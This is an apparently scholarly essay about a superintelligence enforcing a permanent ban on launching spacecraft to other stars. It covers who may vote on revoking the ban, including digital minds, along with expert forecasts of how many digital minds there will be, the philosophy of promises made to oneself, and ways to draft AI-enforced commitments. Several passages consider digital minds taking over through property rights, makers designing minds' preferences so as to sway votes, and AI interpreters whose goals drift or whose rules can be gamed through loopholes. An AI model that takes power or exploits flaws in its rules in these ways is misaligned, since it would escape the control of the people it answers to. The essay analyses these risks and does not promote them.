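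Bostrom and Shulman want principles of non-discrimination mainly to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused subordinate caste. In their earlier paper, they ask whether privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, though they think some might be defensible as a compromise. A rule that excluded minds for having been designed would also exclude children whose parents had chosen some of their preferences, so a government could disenfranchise a generation by requiring parents to make such choices.

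Makers could hide the injustice of denying digital minds a vote by designing them to be content without one. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that such consent protects anyone. They warn that engineers could produce it to order, and that one unusually compliant mind could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. If the excluded minds never complained, the electorate could not tell whether they were being treated well or had been designed not to object.

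Other rights could soften the exclusion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could help digital people take over by giving them more legitimate power. Property rights alone might be enough for a takeover if digital minds became much richer than humans, so withholding the vote would not guarantee that humans stay in control. In many countries, foreign residents have property rights but no national vote, though they can usually apply for citizenship or go home. A designed mind would have no home to return to, and the ban would prevent it from founding one around another star.

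A narrower rule would admit designed minds unless their makers had fixed their answer to the question on the ballot. The registrar could start many instances of the same design, show half of them evidence that a launch is safe and half evidence that it is dangerous, and see whether the two groups' opinions differ. If every instance wanted the launch regardless, the makers had fixed the answer. The test is more practical for software than for children, but the registrar might be creating hundreds of people and misleading some of them in order to examine one. Makers could also pass the test by giving their minds a taste for adventure instead of an opinion. Such minds would respond to evidence and still accept risks that the first voters would have refused, though humans don't lose their votes for being adventurous.

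### How many digital minds, and how soon

Caviola and Saad surveyed the 67 experts in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity to fare well or badly. The experts' median estimates of the chance that someone will have created such a mind were 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of AI researchers and the American public. According to Caviola and Saad, the median respondent in each group put the chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2050 at 50 per cent.

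The experts expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly after the first one. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system and would exist by 2040, and to estimate how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

| Humans matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out those who answered "never" |
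|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much higher because a few experts expected growth to take centuries. The medians are short partly because a company with enough computers to train the first digital mind could probably run many copies of it straight away. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The figures also measure welfare capacity rather than the number of minds, so a few minds with enormous capacities could reach a threshold without adding many voters.

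*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of individual digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a margin of error of several orders of magnitude. Shiller estimated demand for uses such as virtual friends and office workers, and separately projected the supply of computer chips. He concluded that demand would probably limit the number of digital minds more than a shortage of computing would.

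Shiller's numbers do not contradict the experts' 20 per cent for 2030, because he counts systems with observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to learn and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. A registrar who admitted hundreds of millions of these systems would be giving votes only to their makers if the systems feel nothing, but one who turned them away would be creating the class of subjects if they do feel something.

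The systems' own testimony will not settle whether they have experiences. Most of the experts expected a sizeable number of digital minds to claim consistently that they had experiences or deserved legal protection. They expected only a minority of systems without experiences to make such claims falsely, but in a huge population even a small fraction could be a large number of systems. A company that can choose a system's preferences can presumably also choose what the system says about itself. The registrar might compromise by giving a tenth of a vote to each system that has a one in ten chance of having experiences. That would reduce the size of the likely error, but the fraction would certainly be wrong, since each system either has experiences or does not.

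Even with an agreed test for experience, the registrar would not know how many voters there were. Shiller describes one model on one cluster of chips that talks to users as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts a hundred individuals, because he is interested in the roles they play for users. If voters were counted this way, the electorate would grow whenever a companionship app became popular. Caviola and Saad looked for a suitable way to tell one digital mind from another and decided to leave the question out of their survey.

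The forecasts suggest that designed minds will probably be candidates for voter registration before uploads are. The experts' median estimates were a 50 per cent chance that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and a 15 per cent chance that it would be a brain simulation. They also expected companies to produce about 65 per cent of digital minds in the first decade, with most production in the United States and China. If a billion such minds had votes and ten companies had made most of them, a few training decisions could affect whether the ban is kept more than anything said in the campaign.

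## Ruling on a demand to revoke

After a registrar settles who may vote, the superintelligence must still rule on what the vote can do. When the order to launch arrives, it must decide whether the order cancels the original ban or is the kind of plea the ban was meant to resist. On one hypothesis, the ban binds more firmly while the people who authorised it are alive, because others can hold them to their word. But people who can bind themselves can usually release themselves too. The rival hypothesis is that a population of later-born people, altered survivors and digital minds cannot release anyone from the ban because it is not the party that made it. If that population never consented to the ban, however, it has no duty based on consent to keep it.

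### The puzzle of owing something to oneself

Suppose only one person had been alive at the first vote. She told the superintelligence never to launch, and a hundred years later, lucid and well informed, she tells it to launch. Anyone who wants to hold her to her original promise has to say to whom she made it. If she made it to herself, she seems free to release herself, and then it is hard to see how the promise ever bound her.

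In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer turned this puzzle into an argument against all duties to oneself. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out its three premises. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against her. Whoever has a right can waive it, which releases the other person from the duty. Nobody can release herself from a duty. By the first two premises, a person could release herself from a duty to herself, which the third rules out. Singer concluded that there are no such duties, and that a promise to oneself is only a firm resolution. Thomas Hobbes had reasoned similarly in 1651 that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him is not subject to the law, because "he is free, that can be free when he will".

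If Singer is right, the lone voter breaks no duty by changing her mind, and her survival gives the ban no extra force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* divides his opponents by whether they think people can waive duties to themselves.

Many followers of Kant think people cannot release themselves from duties to themselves. They compare these duties with the duty to love one's neighbours, which the neighbours cannot cancel because they cannot stop mattering. This may explain why a person should not humiliate herself for money. But an instruction about spacecraft looks more like a contract, and people can release each other from contracts.

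Paul Schofield's version fits the ban better. He argues that a person has different interests at different times, and can owe a duty to herself at another time of life. A young smoker owes it to her older self not to give her cancer, and only her older self can waive that duty. By the same reasoning, Parfit's young Russian owed it to his older self not to restrict his later choices. The first vote would then look less like Ulysses protecting himself and more like a wrong to the woman of 130 who has to live with it.

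Muñoz objects that this forbids too much. Someone who has her wisdom teeth removed imposes pain on a later self who has not agreed to it, and nobody thinks she does wrong. The same reasoning would allow a voter to restrict her later self for that self's own safety.

A defender of the ban might reverse Schofield's idea and claim that the woman of 130 owes it to the woman of 30 to keep the ban. The first hypothesis would then hold, because the only person who could release her can no longer be reached. But as Schaab points out in *Binding Oneself*, the younger self could have waived such a duty only before there was anybody for it to bind, so nobody could ever use the power of release. A survivor would have to keep every vow she made at 30 for ever, whatever she learned later.

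### Bound until released

The other group accepts that people can release themselves, but holds that the duty is still real. G. A. Cohen answered Hobbes that a sovereign remains subject to a law that covers him until he repeals it. Muñoz gives the example of a student who may drop a course mid-term but has to attend until she signs the form. *The Importance of Self-Promises* (Rosati 2011) defends promises to oneself in the same way. A promise to a friend is also binding, even though the friend could cancel it at any moment.

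Muñoz admits that a duty of this kind may have little force. If he has promised a friend a lift home from the airport, and knows the friend would gladly release him if he rang, he thinks the promise gives him no reason to make the drive, only a reason not to stay at home without ringing. A survivor who wanted to launch would be in much the same position. She would have a duty to cancel the ban first, which is what she is trying to do.

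Schaab replies that cancelling a duty is harder than this suggests, and cites a comparison by Yuliya Kanygina. A medical student injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado. A leading scientist does the same after careful thought, because she judges the possible breakthrough worth the risk to her health. Kanygina thinks both had a duty to themselves not to risk the harm, and that only the scientist released herself from it.

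Schaab also argues that the motive for release must be of the right kind. Someone who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't get out of it because he would rather play video games, since that desire carries no weight from the point of view that created the duty. On this account, the lone voter can release herself only for a reason that would count with someone who feared a race for the stars. A proof that no launcher could dominate the others would qualify, but a wish to own a galaxy would not, however calmly she held it. Rosati thinks the real difficulty with promises to oneself is distinguishing releasing oneself from simply breaking one's word, and the superintelligence would have to draw the same distinction.

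Schofield is not persuaded that a duty one can cancel really binds. He compares a person under such a duty to a prisoner with the keys to her own handcuffs. The first voters avoided that weakness by giving somebody else the power to release them, as Ulysses did. This made the restraint effective, but it leaves open whether they may take that power back. Daniel Kading, an early critic of Singer, noted that people who receive a promise sometimes cannot cancel it, because they have promised not to or have transferred the power to a third party. If the first voters transferred their power to the superintelligence, even a unanimous request from the survivors would not be enough. The superintelligence would have to judge whether their reasons were good, and that is a lot of discretion to read into an instruction only to refuse.

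### What the survivors owe one another

The lone voter is a simplification, because the people who adopted the ban also made promises to each other. In *Of the Social Contract*, Rousseau accepted the maxim that nobody is bound by promises made to himself. He denied that it applied to a citizen, since owing something to oneself differs from owing it to a whole of which one is a part. So a survivor who wants to launch can't excuse herself from the ban, because the other survivors have a claim on her restraint.

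Rousseau thought that no fundamental law can bind the people as a whole. The people has nobody else within the state to owe anything to, so it resembles an individual who makes a contract with himself. If Rousseau is right, the survivors could revoke the precommitment together, even though no single survivor could.

It is less obvious how many of them would have to agree. Gilbert (2009) argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people who intend to do something together can drop the plan only if they all agree, unless they have arranged otherwise. In her example, Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop when Queenie announces that she is going no further. Rom can object that she can't just decide that. He would have no complaint if she had asked whether he minded, or if they had agreed at the start that she could stop whenever she liked.

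If Gilbert's rule applied strictly to the ban, a single survivor could keep it in force. But the first voters adopted the ban by a majority, which suggests that they had arranged for most of them to act for all. It is doubtful that this arrangement covered lifting the ban, since they also told the superintelligence to refuse for ever. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* describes a weaker undertaking, in which someone takes on an obligation to another person but keeps the power to release herself. States often sign treaties of this kind, with a clause that lets them withdraw. A permanent ban has no such clause, so no survivor can withdraw from it on their own. It seems reasonable to let a majority of the survivors lift the ban as it applies to themselves, if they have the right kind of reason, because few people would knowingly give every stranger on the electoral roll a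 permanent veto.

Each survivor therefore has a firmer duty to keep the bargain than a descendant would have, because she took part in it and the people she made it with can still insist on it. But the survivors as a group can also release people from it, which a dead generation cannot do. The first hypothesis is right about individuals, but misleading if it implies that survival makes the ban harder to lift.

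### People who never agreed

Ronquist's *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* summarises the ordinary view of promising, on which only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. A passer-by who meets Queenie and Rom can't release Queenie by telling her she may go home. Later-born people and newly made minds are in the same position, so their order doesn't release the survivors from what they owe one another, however large their majority.

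But the passer-by does not have to go shopping either. Likewise, if a mind is too much of a stranger to the first vote to cancel it, the consent given in that vote is no reason for the mind to give up the stars. Defenders of the ban cannot deny the mind a say because it was absent from the vote and then treat it as if it had agreed. Beck's reply to Parfit implies that the same is true of a survivor who has changed too much to count as the person who voted.

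They might argue instead that even if the newcomers owe nothing, the superintelligence accepted an instruction to refuse, and the newcomers did not give that instruction. That is true, but a promise to one person does not create a right over another. Suppose a woman promises her sister that she will stop the neighbours from building a shed on their own land. The neighbours cannot release her from the promise, but she still has no right to block their lorries. She would need a reason that applied to the neighbours, such as their belonging to an association that forbids sheds or their planning to store explosives in it.

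The ban needs a reason to bind newcomers. If they belong to the same lasting people as the first voters, they can inherit the ban as citizens inherit a national debt. But they then also inherit a share in that people's power to change its decisions. Rousseau thought this power unlimited, while Ferrara would confine it to changes that other generations could reasonably accept. On either view, if the surviving first voters enforce the ban on newcomers as fellow citizens, they must also count the newcomers' votes.

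Alternatively, the launch may be so dangerous that nobody has a right to carry it out, in which case the ban applies to newcomers too. Muñoz suggests, as a rough idea that he cannot derive from any theory, that some duties, such as the duty not to kill, are too important for anyone to waive for trivial reasons. Perhaps people who stood to lose everything in a race for the stars could accept that risk for themselves, but not for everyone else.

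The second hypothesis is therefore half of a correct argument. A changed population may lack the authority to release the superintelligence from a commitment based on consent, but only because the commitment was never about that population.

### The advantage of being enforced

Philosophers can leave open who made the commitment, or whether an upload is the same person, but if a superintelligence refuses to revoke the ban while it considers these questions, the ban stays in force, as its supporters want. In an ordinary country, a majority that considers an old law illegitimate can sometimes act first and leave the courts to rule afterwards. Here it could not, because no spacecraft would leave until the superintelligence agreed.

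Keeping the ban in place while people dispute who may revoke it can be sensible. If the superintelligence wrongly refuses a launch this year, it can approve one next year, but it may be unable to call back self-copying spacecraft. This reasoning is weaker if the delay lasts for centuries, because people die waiting and lose what they could have done with the time. Supporters of the ban would also have a motive to prolong the dispute, for example by commissioning more reports on personal identity.

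The survivors are alive, so the superintelligence can ask them whether they would lift the ban instead of predicting their answer to save time. Schaab quotes Schofield's remark that a visitor who knows a homeowner would let him in still needs her actual permission to enter. By the same standard, neither a release nor a refusal can be established by predicting what the survivors would say.

### A hypothetical ruling

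In this hypothetical case, set a century after the first vote, the electorate has 4.5 billion voters in three groups. Each digital mind has qualified for a full vote under whatever rules apply to copies and designed minds.

| Group | Voters | Share for revoking | Votes for revoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving authorisers | 900 million | 40% | 360 million |
| Later-born people | 600 million | 80% | 480 million |
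| Digital minds | 3 billion | 95% | 2.85 billion |

In a second, otherwise identical version of the case, the makers of the digital minds designed them to favour the ban, and only 5 per cent of the minds, or 150 million, want to revoke it.

| Voting rule | If 95% of digital minds want to revoke | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | Ban stays, 40% for revoking | Ban stays, 40% |
| All humans | Ban ends, 56% | Ban ends, 56% |
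| One vote for everyone | Ban ends, 82% | Ban stays, 22% |
| A majority in every group | Ban stays, survivors refuse | Ban stays, survivors and digital minds refuse |
| A majority in two of the three groups | Ban ends | Ban stays |

A vote among survivors alone is a suitable way to determine whether the people who gave the instruction have withdrawn it, and they have not. Such a vote is much harder to defend as a way to decide what happens to the stars, because it excludes 3.6 billion of the 4.5 billion voters.

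A single vote treats everyone who lives under the ban alike, but in both versions of the case the digital minds decide the result on their own. They would end the ban in the first version and keep it in the second, even if every human voted the other way. With the humans divided as they are, the result depends on whether at least 47 per cent of the digital minds favour revocation.

Weighting votes could reduce the digital minds' influence, but weighting them by how much the decision affects each voter, as Gosseries would prefer, would probably not help the humans. In the second version, the human majority would prevail only if each digital mind's vote counted for less than a fifteenth of a human's. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify so small a fraction for a mind the law already recognises as a full voter.

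Separate majorities protect each group from being outnumbered. In Switzerland, for example, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In November 2020 a proposal on corporate responsibility failed under this rule although 50.7 per cent of voters supported it. In the hypothetical case, half of the survivors, who are a tenth of the whole electorate, could block a launch that everybody else wanted. Their veto would not weaken as they died, so if only a thousand survivors remained, 500 of them could still block a launch that billions of people wanted.

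The protection also depends on which outcome is the default. If the ban lapsed unless every group voted to renew it, the same voters with the same opinions would end it, because 80 per cent of the later-born would vote against renewal. Separate majorities therefore add to the advantage an enforced ban already has. They also require a clear boundary between the groups, and an upload of an original voter might belong to two of them.

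All these rules depend on who agreed to count votes together. Like Madison, Rousseau thought that majority rule rests on an earlier agreement, but he held that everyone must have accepted it at least once. We can't expect 4.5 billion voters to be unanimous, but his point explains why it matters when the groups became one electorate. If the survivors had admitted later-born people and digital minds as equal citizens long before the dispute, they could hardly demand a separate count once they were in the minority. If a coalition had forced three billion new voters onto the roll the month before, the survivors' case for a separate count would be much stronger.

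Where the groups have long voted together, a single vote is the best measure of what the population wants. The survivors' vote should be counted separately to determine whether the original authorisers have released anyone from the precommitment. The superintelligence would need both results and should not merge them into one percentage.

### What the totals leave out

These counts don't show whether the demand is the temptation that the first voters foresaw. An 82 per cent majority might want to revoke because someone has discovered a cheat-proof way to divide the stars, or because a campaign promised every voter a planet. Even the survivors' 40 per cent is ambiguous because, like the Brexit figures, it may combine converts with original opponents. If 60 per cent of the survivors originally voted for the ban, the 360 million who now want to revoke it might include no converts.

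The superintelligence could begin with the reasons people give for revoking the ban. If Schaab is right about motives, it should look for reasons that answer the fear behind the ban. People who want a galaxy can learn to argue from fairness, so it should also test whether the stated reason is the real one. It could ask the same voters whether they would still want the launch under the same scheme if they gained nothing. If support among the later-born fell from 80 per cent to 30, most of those supporters probably wanted the gain. The checks for enhanced voters also apply to designed minds.

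New information can make a change of mind look much more like a release. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes an argument by Thomas Hill that people may reconsider a promise to themselves when they learn something they had not anticipated. In Schaab's example, someone promises herself to save for a laptop, then learns that her salary will rise, so she can buy it straight away. The news removes the reason for the promise. *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* argues that unexpected events can also dissolve joint commitments.

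For the ban, the information has to be new to the first voters and relevant to what worried them. They already knew that the stars were valuable, so a more exact estimate of the stars' value changes little and may only strengthen the temptation. A method of inspection that would expose any cheat years before it could succeed would be relevant, but the superintelligence should also ask whether the first voters had considered such a method and rejected it. If they had, the second voters would need to show what had improved.

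If a demand to revoke persists, that helps to rule out a panic or a passing enthusiasm. But it could still come from temptation, since the stars will still be there in fifty years. The superintelligence should follow the same individuals rather than the total, because support could stay at 82 per cent even if earlier supporters had withdrawn and new minds had replaced them.

The surviving authorisers can testify to what they feared, though letters, speeches and interviews from the time of the vote would be more reliable than their memories. If the records show that most supporters feared domination by the first launcher, a solution to that problem deserves great weight. If many of them thought that people should leave the other stars alone whoever got there first, a fair division would not address their objection. Survivors who wrote that they feared domination and now accept the solution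 are better witnesses than survivors who opposed the ban from the beginning.

This evidence can shift the odds much more than the vote, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the superintelligence first thinks it equally likely that the voters are giving in to temptation and that they are correcting a mistake. If an 82 per cent majority is equally likely in either case, the vote leaves the odds even. Independent engineers then try for years to cheat the proposed division and fail. If that is four times as likely when the voters are correcting a mistake, the odds that they are doing so become four to one, or 80 per cent. If support then holds steady among the same individuals, and that is one and a half times as likely when they are correcting a mistake, the odds rise to six to one, or about 86 per cent. The calculation again requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent,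 and a superintelligence might reasonably want better odds than six to one before an irreversible launch.

The same 82 per cent could therefore lead to two different rulings. Suppose support rose after a coalition promised land around other stars, and collapses when the promise is withdrawn. Suppose also that the coalition's members built most of the digital minds. The superintelligence should then refuse the demand and give the danger as its reason, because the survivors' refusal has no authority over the other 3.6 billion.

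Suppose instead that the inspection method works and removes the danger feared in the old records, and that people who would gain nothing from the launch have supported it for decades. The 60 per cent of surviving authorisers who still want the ban can then hold the other 40 per cent to their bargain, perhaps by insisting that they take no part in the launch. But they cannot bind people who never made that bargain, and they have already voted in the general count. The superintelligence should therefore obey the launch order, even though the original authorisers have not released it from the ban.

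## Writing a commitment that can survive these changes

The launch order is hard to rule on in large part because the first voters told the superintelligence to refuse for ever without saying who would count as a voter in a hundred years or what might justify a change of course. A better draft would have to cover both points before anybody knew whether long lives, altered minds or digital voters would come first.

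### An AI that keeps the original meaning

Constitutions have always depended on people to enforce them, and people forget them, reinterpret them and die. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could end this dependence. They think an AI-run institution could pursue a fixed goal for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume engineers will have learned to give an AI the goals they intend, a problem they describe as unsolved.

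Their method starts with storing a mind that can answer questions about the commitment. A text records little of what its writers thought, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never saw. The first voters could spend years discussing borderline cases, such as whether a probe that only repairs itself counts as self-copying, with an AI and then save that AI as the ban's official interpreter. Engineers would keep copies in many places and use intact copies to correct damaged ones.

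The AI systems that enforce the ban from day to day would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might shift their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting a fresh copy of the saved interpreter whenever a new or important question comes up. The fresh copy's goals have had no time to drift, and it learns only what it needs to judge the case. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders, and if the order changed their conclusions, something would be wrong. It would also be a warning sign if a fresh copy heard a fair summary of what a more experienced system wanted and was sure that this broke a rule the original had never wanted broken.

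This would preserve the authorisers' text and intent better than any court has, but not their ability to reconsider. A survivor who has thought about the stars for a century and now favours a launch is in the same position as the experienced system. A fresh interpreter, which knows what she wanted at 30, would reject her conclusion as drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that whether a change is drift or a proper response to new information depends on the original goal. So if the first voters wanted a good enough argument to override the ban, they would have to explain this to the interpreter before saving it.

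Fresh copies also share the original's faults. The interpreter might have learned to count a craft as self-copying only if it builds a complete duplicate. A company could then design craft that each build half of a successor, and pairs of them could fill the galaxy. Every fresh copy would approve the design, whatever order it received the evidence in. Voting among the copies would not correct this error, because they would all share it and voting removes only random errors.

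The institution could try to avoid arguments that exploit such faults. In an extreme version that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, it would halt progress in philosophy, and perhaps in technology, so that nothing came up that the original had not considered. But that would also prevent anyone from discovering that the original was wrong. While the first voters are alive, they can at least say that the company's craft are exactly what they meant to forbid. The commitment could let them correct the interpreter's reading, though somebody would have to distinguish a correction from a change of mind.

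Reliable enforcement can still allow change. The same three writers think an institution could resist all sources of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic voting. It could prevent a revolution and still let the population change the system by voting. The drafters' main task is to choose those exceptions.

### How long constitutions last now

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 had a life expectancy of about 19 years. Only about a fifth last 50 years. The match with Jefferson's 19 years is a coincidence, since coups, wars and changes of regime end constitutions more often than the deaths of their makers do.

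Constitutions lasted longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed and written with more groups taking part. These are correlations, and a peaceful country may find it easier to do all three. Still, a people that can amend its constitution plausibly has less need to discard it. An AI-enforced constitution would survive even if it were hard to amend, so its drafters would have less reason to make amendment easy. But their successors would need easy amendment more, because they could no longer escape a bad constitution by ignoring it.

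### A fixed expiry date

The simplest clause ends the commitment on a set date unless people renew it. Jefferson, who distrusted repeal, thought such a law "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". With an expiry date, the law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, and they face the obstacles that its opponents would otherwise face in repealing it. The commitment can also expire without the agreement of a superintelligence that has orders to refuse repeal.

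In the *Better Futures* series, which includes his essay on lock-in, MacAskill (2025) revives the proposal for a world with AGI. He wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorise them. He thinks the case is strongest where nobody yet has the wisdom to know the right decision, such as on rights for AI systems and the use of resources in space. He concedes that Jefferson's argument would not apply to an immortal generation, but he suspects that over long enough periods we should treat later stages of the same person as different people, which would restore the argument.

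MacAskill also suggests measuring the term by computation instead of calendar time. A society of fast digital minds might then revisit its laws sooner, as it presumably should, but the term could end much earlier than the drafters expected. If they set it at the amount of computation the world would do in 20 years at the current rate, and the rate then doubled every year, it would expire in just under four years. Anyone with enough computers could also shorten the term deliberately by running more computation.

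A fixed date usually fails because people prepare for it. MacAskill admits that they might spend huge resources competing for influence before a reauthorisation. A law can also lapse because nobody gets round to renewing it or its supporters lack the votes. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended when Congress did not renew it. A legislature can pass such a law again, but it could not recall self-copying spacecraft launched after a commitment had lapsed.

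The first voters could reduce the danger by letting only part of their commitment expire. They made launching illegal and told the superintelligence to refuse any later order to launch. If just the instruction to refuse expired, launching would still be illegal, so a coalition with a rocket ready would gain nothing from a missed deadline. A later majority could change the law, and the superintelligence would then obey.

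### Renewal when the survivors become a minority

Another clause would require a renewal vote once the survivor share fell below a set level, such as half. At that level, the vote would come when most of the people living under the ban had never had a say in it. The drafters would have to guess how fast newcomers would arrive, but not how long anyone would live. The table applies the earlier formula for births in a population without ageing, and compares the results with those for eight billion authorisers joined by a million digital minds that keep doubling.

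| How newcomers arrive | Share falls to 50% | Share falls to 25% | Share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births at 0.5% a year | 139 years | 277 years | 461 years |
| Births at 1% a year | 69 years | 139 years | 230 years |
| Digital minds doubling every year | 13 years | 14.6 years | 16.1 years |
| Digital minds doubling every month | 13 months | 14.6 months | 16.1 months |

If women had only one child on average, a trigger set at 50 per cent would never fire. Setting a lower threshold would not protect drafters against fast copying. Lowering it from half to a quarter would delay the vote by 69 years if births added 1 per cent a year to the population, but by only about seven weeks if digital minds doubled every month.

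People could also bring the vote forward on purpose. With eight billion survivors and six billion newcomers, a coalition that made two billion copies of its members would reduce the survivors' share of the population to half. If the copies could vote immediately, they would take part in the renewal vote that their creation had triggered.

A change in record-keeping might be enough to block the vote. If there were 4.9 billion survivors and 5.1 billion newcomers, the survivors' share would be 49 per cent and a vote would be due. But if 200 million of the newcomers were uploads of dead authorisers, a registrar who favoured the ban could reclassify them as survivors, raising the share to 51 per cent and preventing the vote. Supporters of the ban could also limit births or keep new minds off the roll.

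### What property lawyers learned about measuring by lives

Property law has for centuries included terms that depend on how long people live. The common law's rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future an owner can control property. In the classic statement by the American lawyer John Chipman Gray, an interest in property must take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of "some life in being" at its creation. A man can leave his farm to his first grandchild to reach 21, because his children are alive or already conceived when he dies, and any grandchild who reaches 21 will do so within about 21 years of a parent's death. He cannot leave it to his first descendant to walk on Mars, because that might happen 500 years later.

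The people whose lives measure the term need no connection to the property, so lawyers often choose a royal family, which is large and well documented. An English testator who died in 1926 tied up his estate until 20 years after the death of the last survivor among the roughly 120 descendants of Queen Victoria alive when he died. The courts upheld the will in *Re Villar*. In 2023 Disney used the living descendants of King Charles III the same way in an agreement about its land in Florida.

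With ordinary lifespans, such a term lasts roughly a century. If people did not age and one in 2,000 died each year, the last of 120 people would die after about 10,700 years on average. A stored upload might never die, so a lawyer allowed to name one could tie up a farm for ever without breaking the rule. The rule serves its purpose only if lives end after a fairly predictable time.

In 2009 the British Parliament replaced lives in being with a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts in England and Wales. The drafters of a ban could combine the two methods by holding the renewal vote when the survivor share fell to half, but never before year 20 or after year 100. In the table's examples, the vote would take place in year 69 with births at 1 per cent a year, and in year 100 instead of 139 with slower births. With either kind of copying, it would be delayed until year 20. The limits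 would give people time to notice a sudden increase in new voters, but people would still need a way to decide which of them should count.

### Deciding in advance who may vote

The drafters could fix the rules for admitting new voters when they adopt the ban. Before the first digital mind exists, nobody knows which side digital minds will take, so people can discuss the rules on their merits. That would be much harder later. MacAskill expects that digital beings with full political rights would quickly have almost all the votes. Once pollsters could predict how these beings would vote on the launch, nearly everyone would judge a proposal to admit them by its effect on the result.

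Rules of this kind tend to fail when they become outdated and the people they favour control any change. Swiss men rejected votes for women in national elections by two to one in 1959, and accepted them by about the same margin in 1971. Women had to wait for the men to change their minds, but the men could vote again. An AI-enforced rule might not allow a second referendum, and the saved interpreter would apply the drafters' idea of a person. If the drafters had never imagined two people joining their brains, the interpreter would have little basis for deciding whether the result had one vote or two.

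General voting criteria would stay usable longer than a list of eligible kinds of mind. For example, a requirement to have lived under the ban for 20 years could apply to a joined mind as easily as to an immigrant. But if MacAskill is right that nobody yet knows what rights AI systems should have, even good criteria should come up for review. The drafters would then have to say who votes at the review. The obvious answer is everyone already on the electoral roll, as in Switzerland, where only men voted on whether to give women the vote in federal elections.

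### A delay before release

The remaining clause lets a later majority end the ban, but only after a wait and a second vote. Sweden has a similar rule for constitutional amendments, which parliament must pass twice with a general election in between. The wait allows time for a panic to pass and for engineers to test a proposed division of the stars.

Delaying a launch by 30 years would give up very little of what the launch could gain. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the part of the universe humanity could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so the delay would lose about six billionths of it. The loss would be much greater for people who hoped to see another star but died during the wait.

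When a waiting period between two votes fails, it is usually because people use it to prepare for the second vote. Digital minds that doubled every year would multiply about a billionfold in 30 years, so the second majority might include hardly anyone from the first. The drafters could require the second vote to produce two majorities for the launch, one among all voters and one among those who were on the roll when the demand was first made. New voters could not then approve the launch on their own, but existing supporters might still edit their convictions so that they never wavered.

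A delay is most dangerous in an emergency. If astronomers found that something would make the solar system uninhabitable in ten years, everyone would die before a 30-year wait to lift the ban was over. The drafters could add an exception for emergencies, but any coalition that wanted to lift the ban quickly would then have a reason to declare an emergency.

### Deals that have to come early

Keeping every commitment short also has a drawback. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good agreements are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner can buy insurance against lightning only before it strikes.

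In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is therefore worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

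Such a bargain becomes harder to reach as one side becomes more likely to win. On the same assumptions, a country with a 75 per cent chance of winning would value the gamble at 1,000 units and still accept an equal split. With a 95 per cent chance, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 units and refuse. Forethought estimates that a country would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning were below roughly 92 per cent.

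The launch ban could be a deal of this kind, if countries accepted it because none of them knew whose spacecraft would be ready first. If it expired after 20 years with one country far ahead, that country would have little reason to renew it. Forethought sees this as a general problem with fixed terms. The stronger side can demand better terms when the deal is renegotiated, and if both sides expect the deal to end soon, they may compete for a stronger position until it breaks down.

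Yet temporary terms can also make an agreement possible. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The interim status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. Forethought suggests that the provision for review may have made the treaty feasible. The treaty did not expire after 30 years and is still in force. A scheduled review lets people reconsider an agreement without setting a date on which all its restraints end.

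In the comments on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the 2026 paper, a reader objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they could. The full paper relies on new kinds of enforcement to prevent this. Two rivals might jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the deal, or each might install AI systems that would hold it to the terms against its own later interests. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but notes that each side might struggle to check what the other's system would do.

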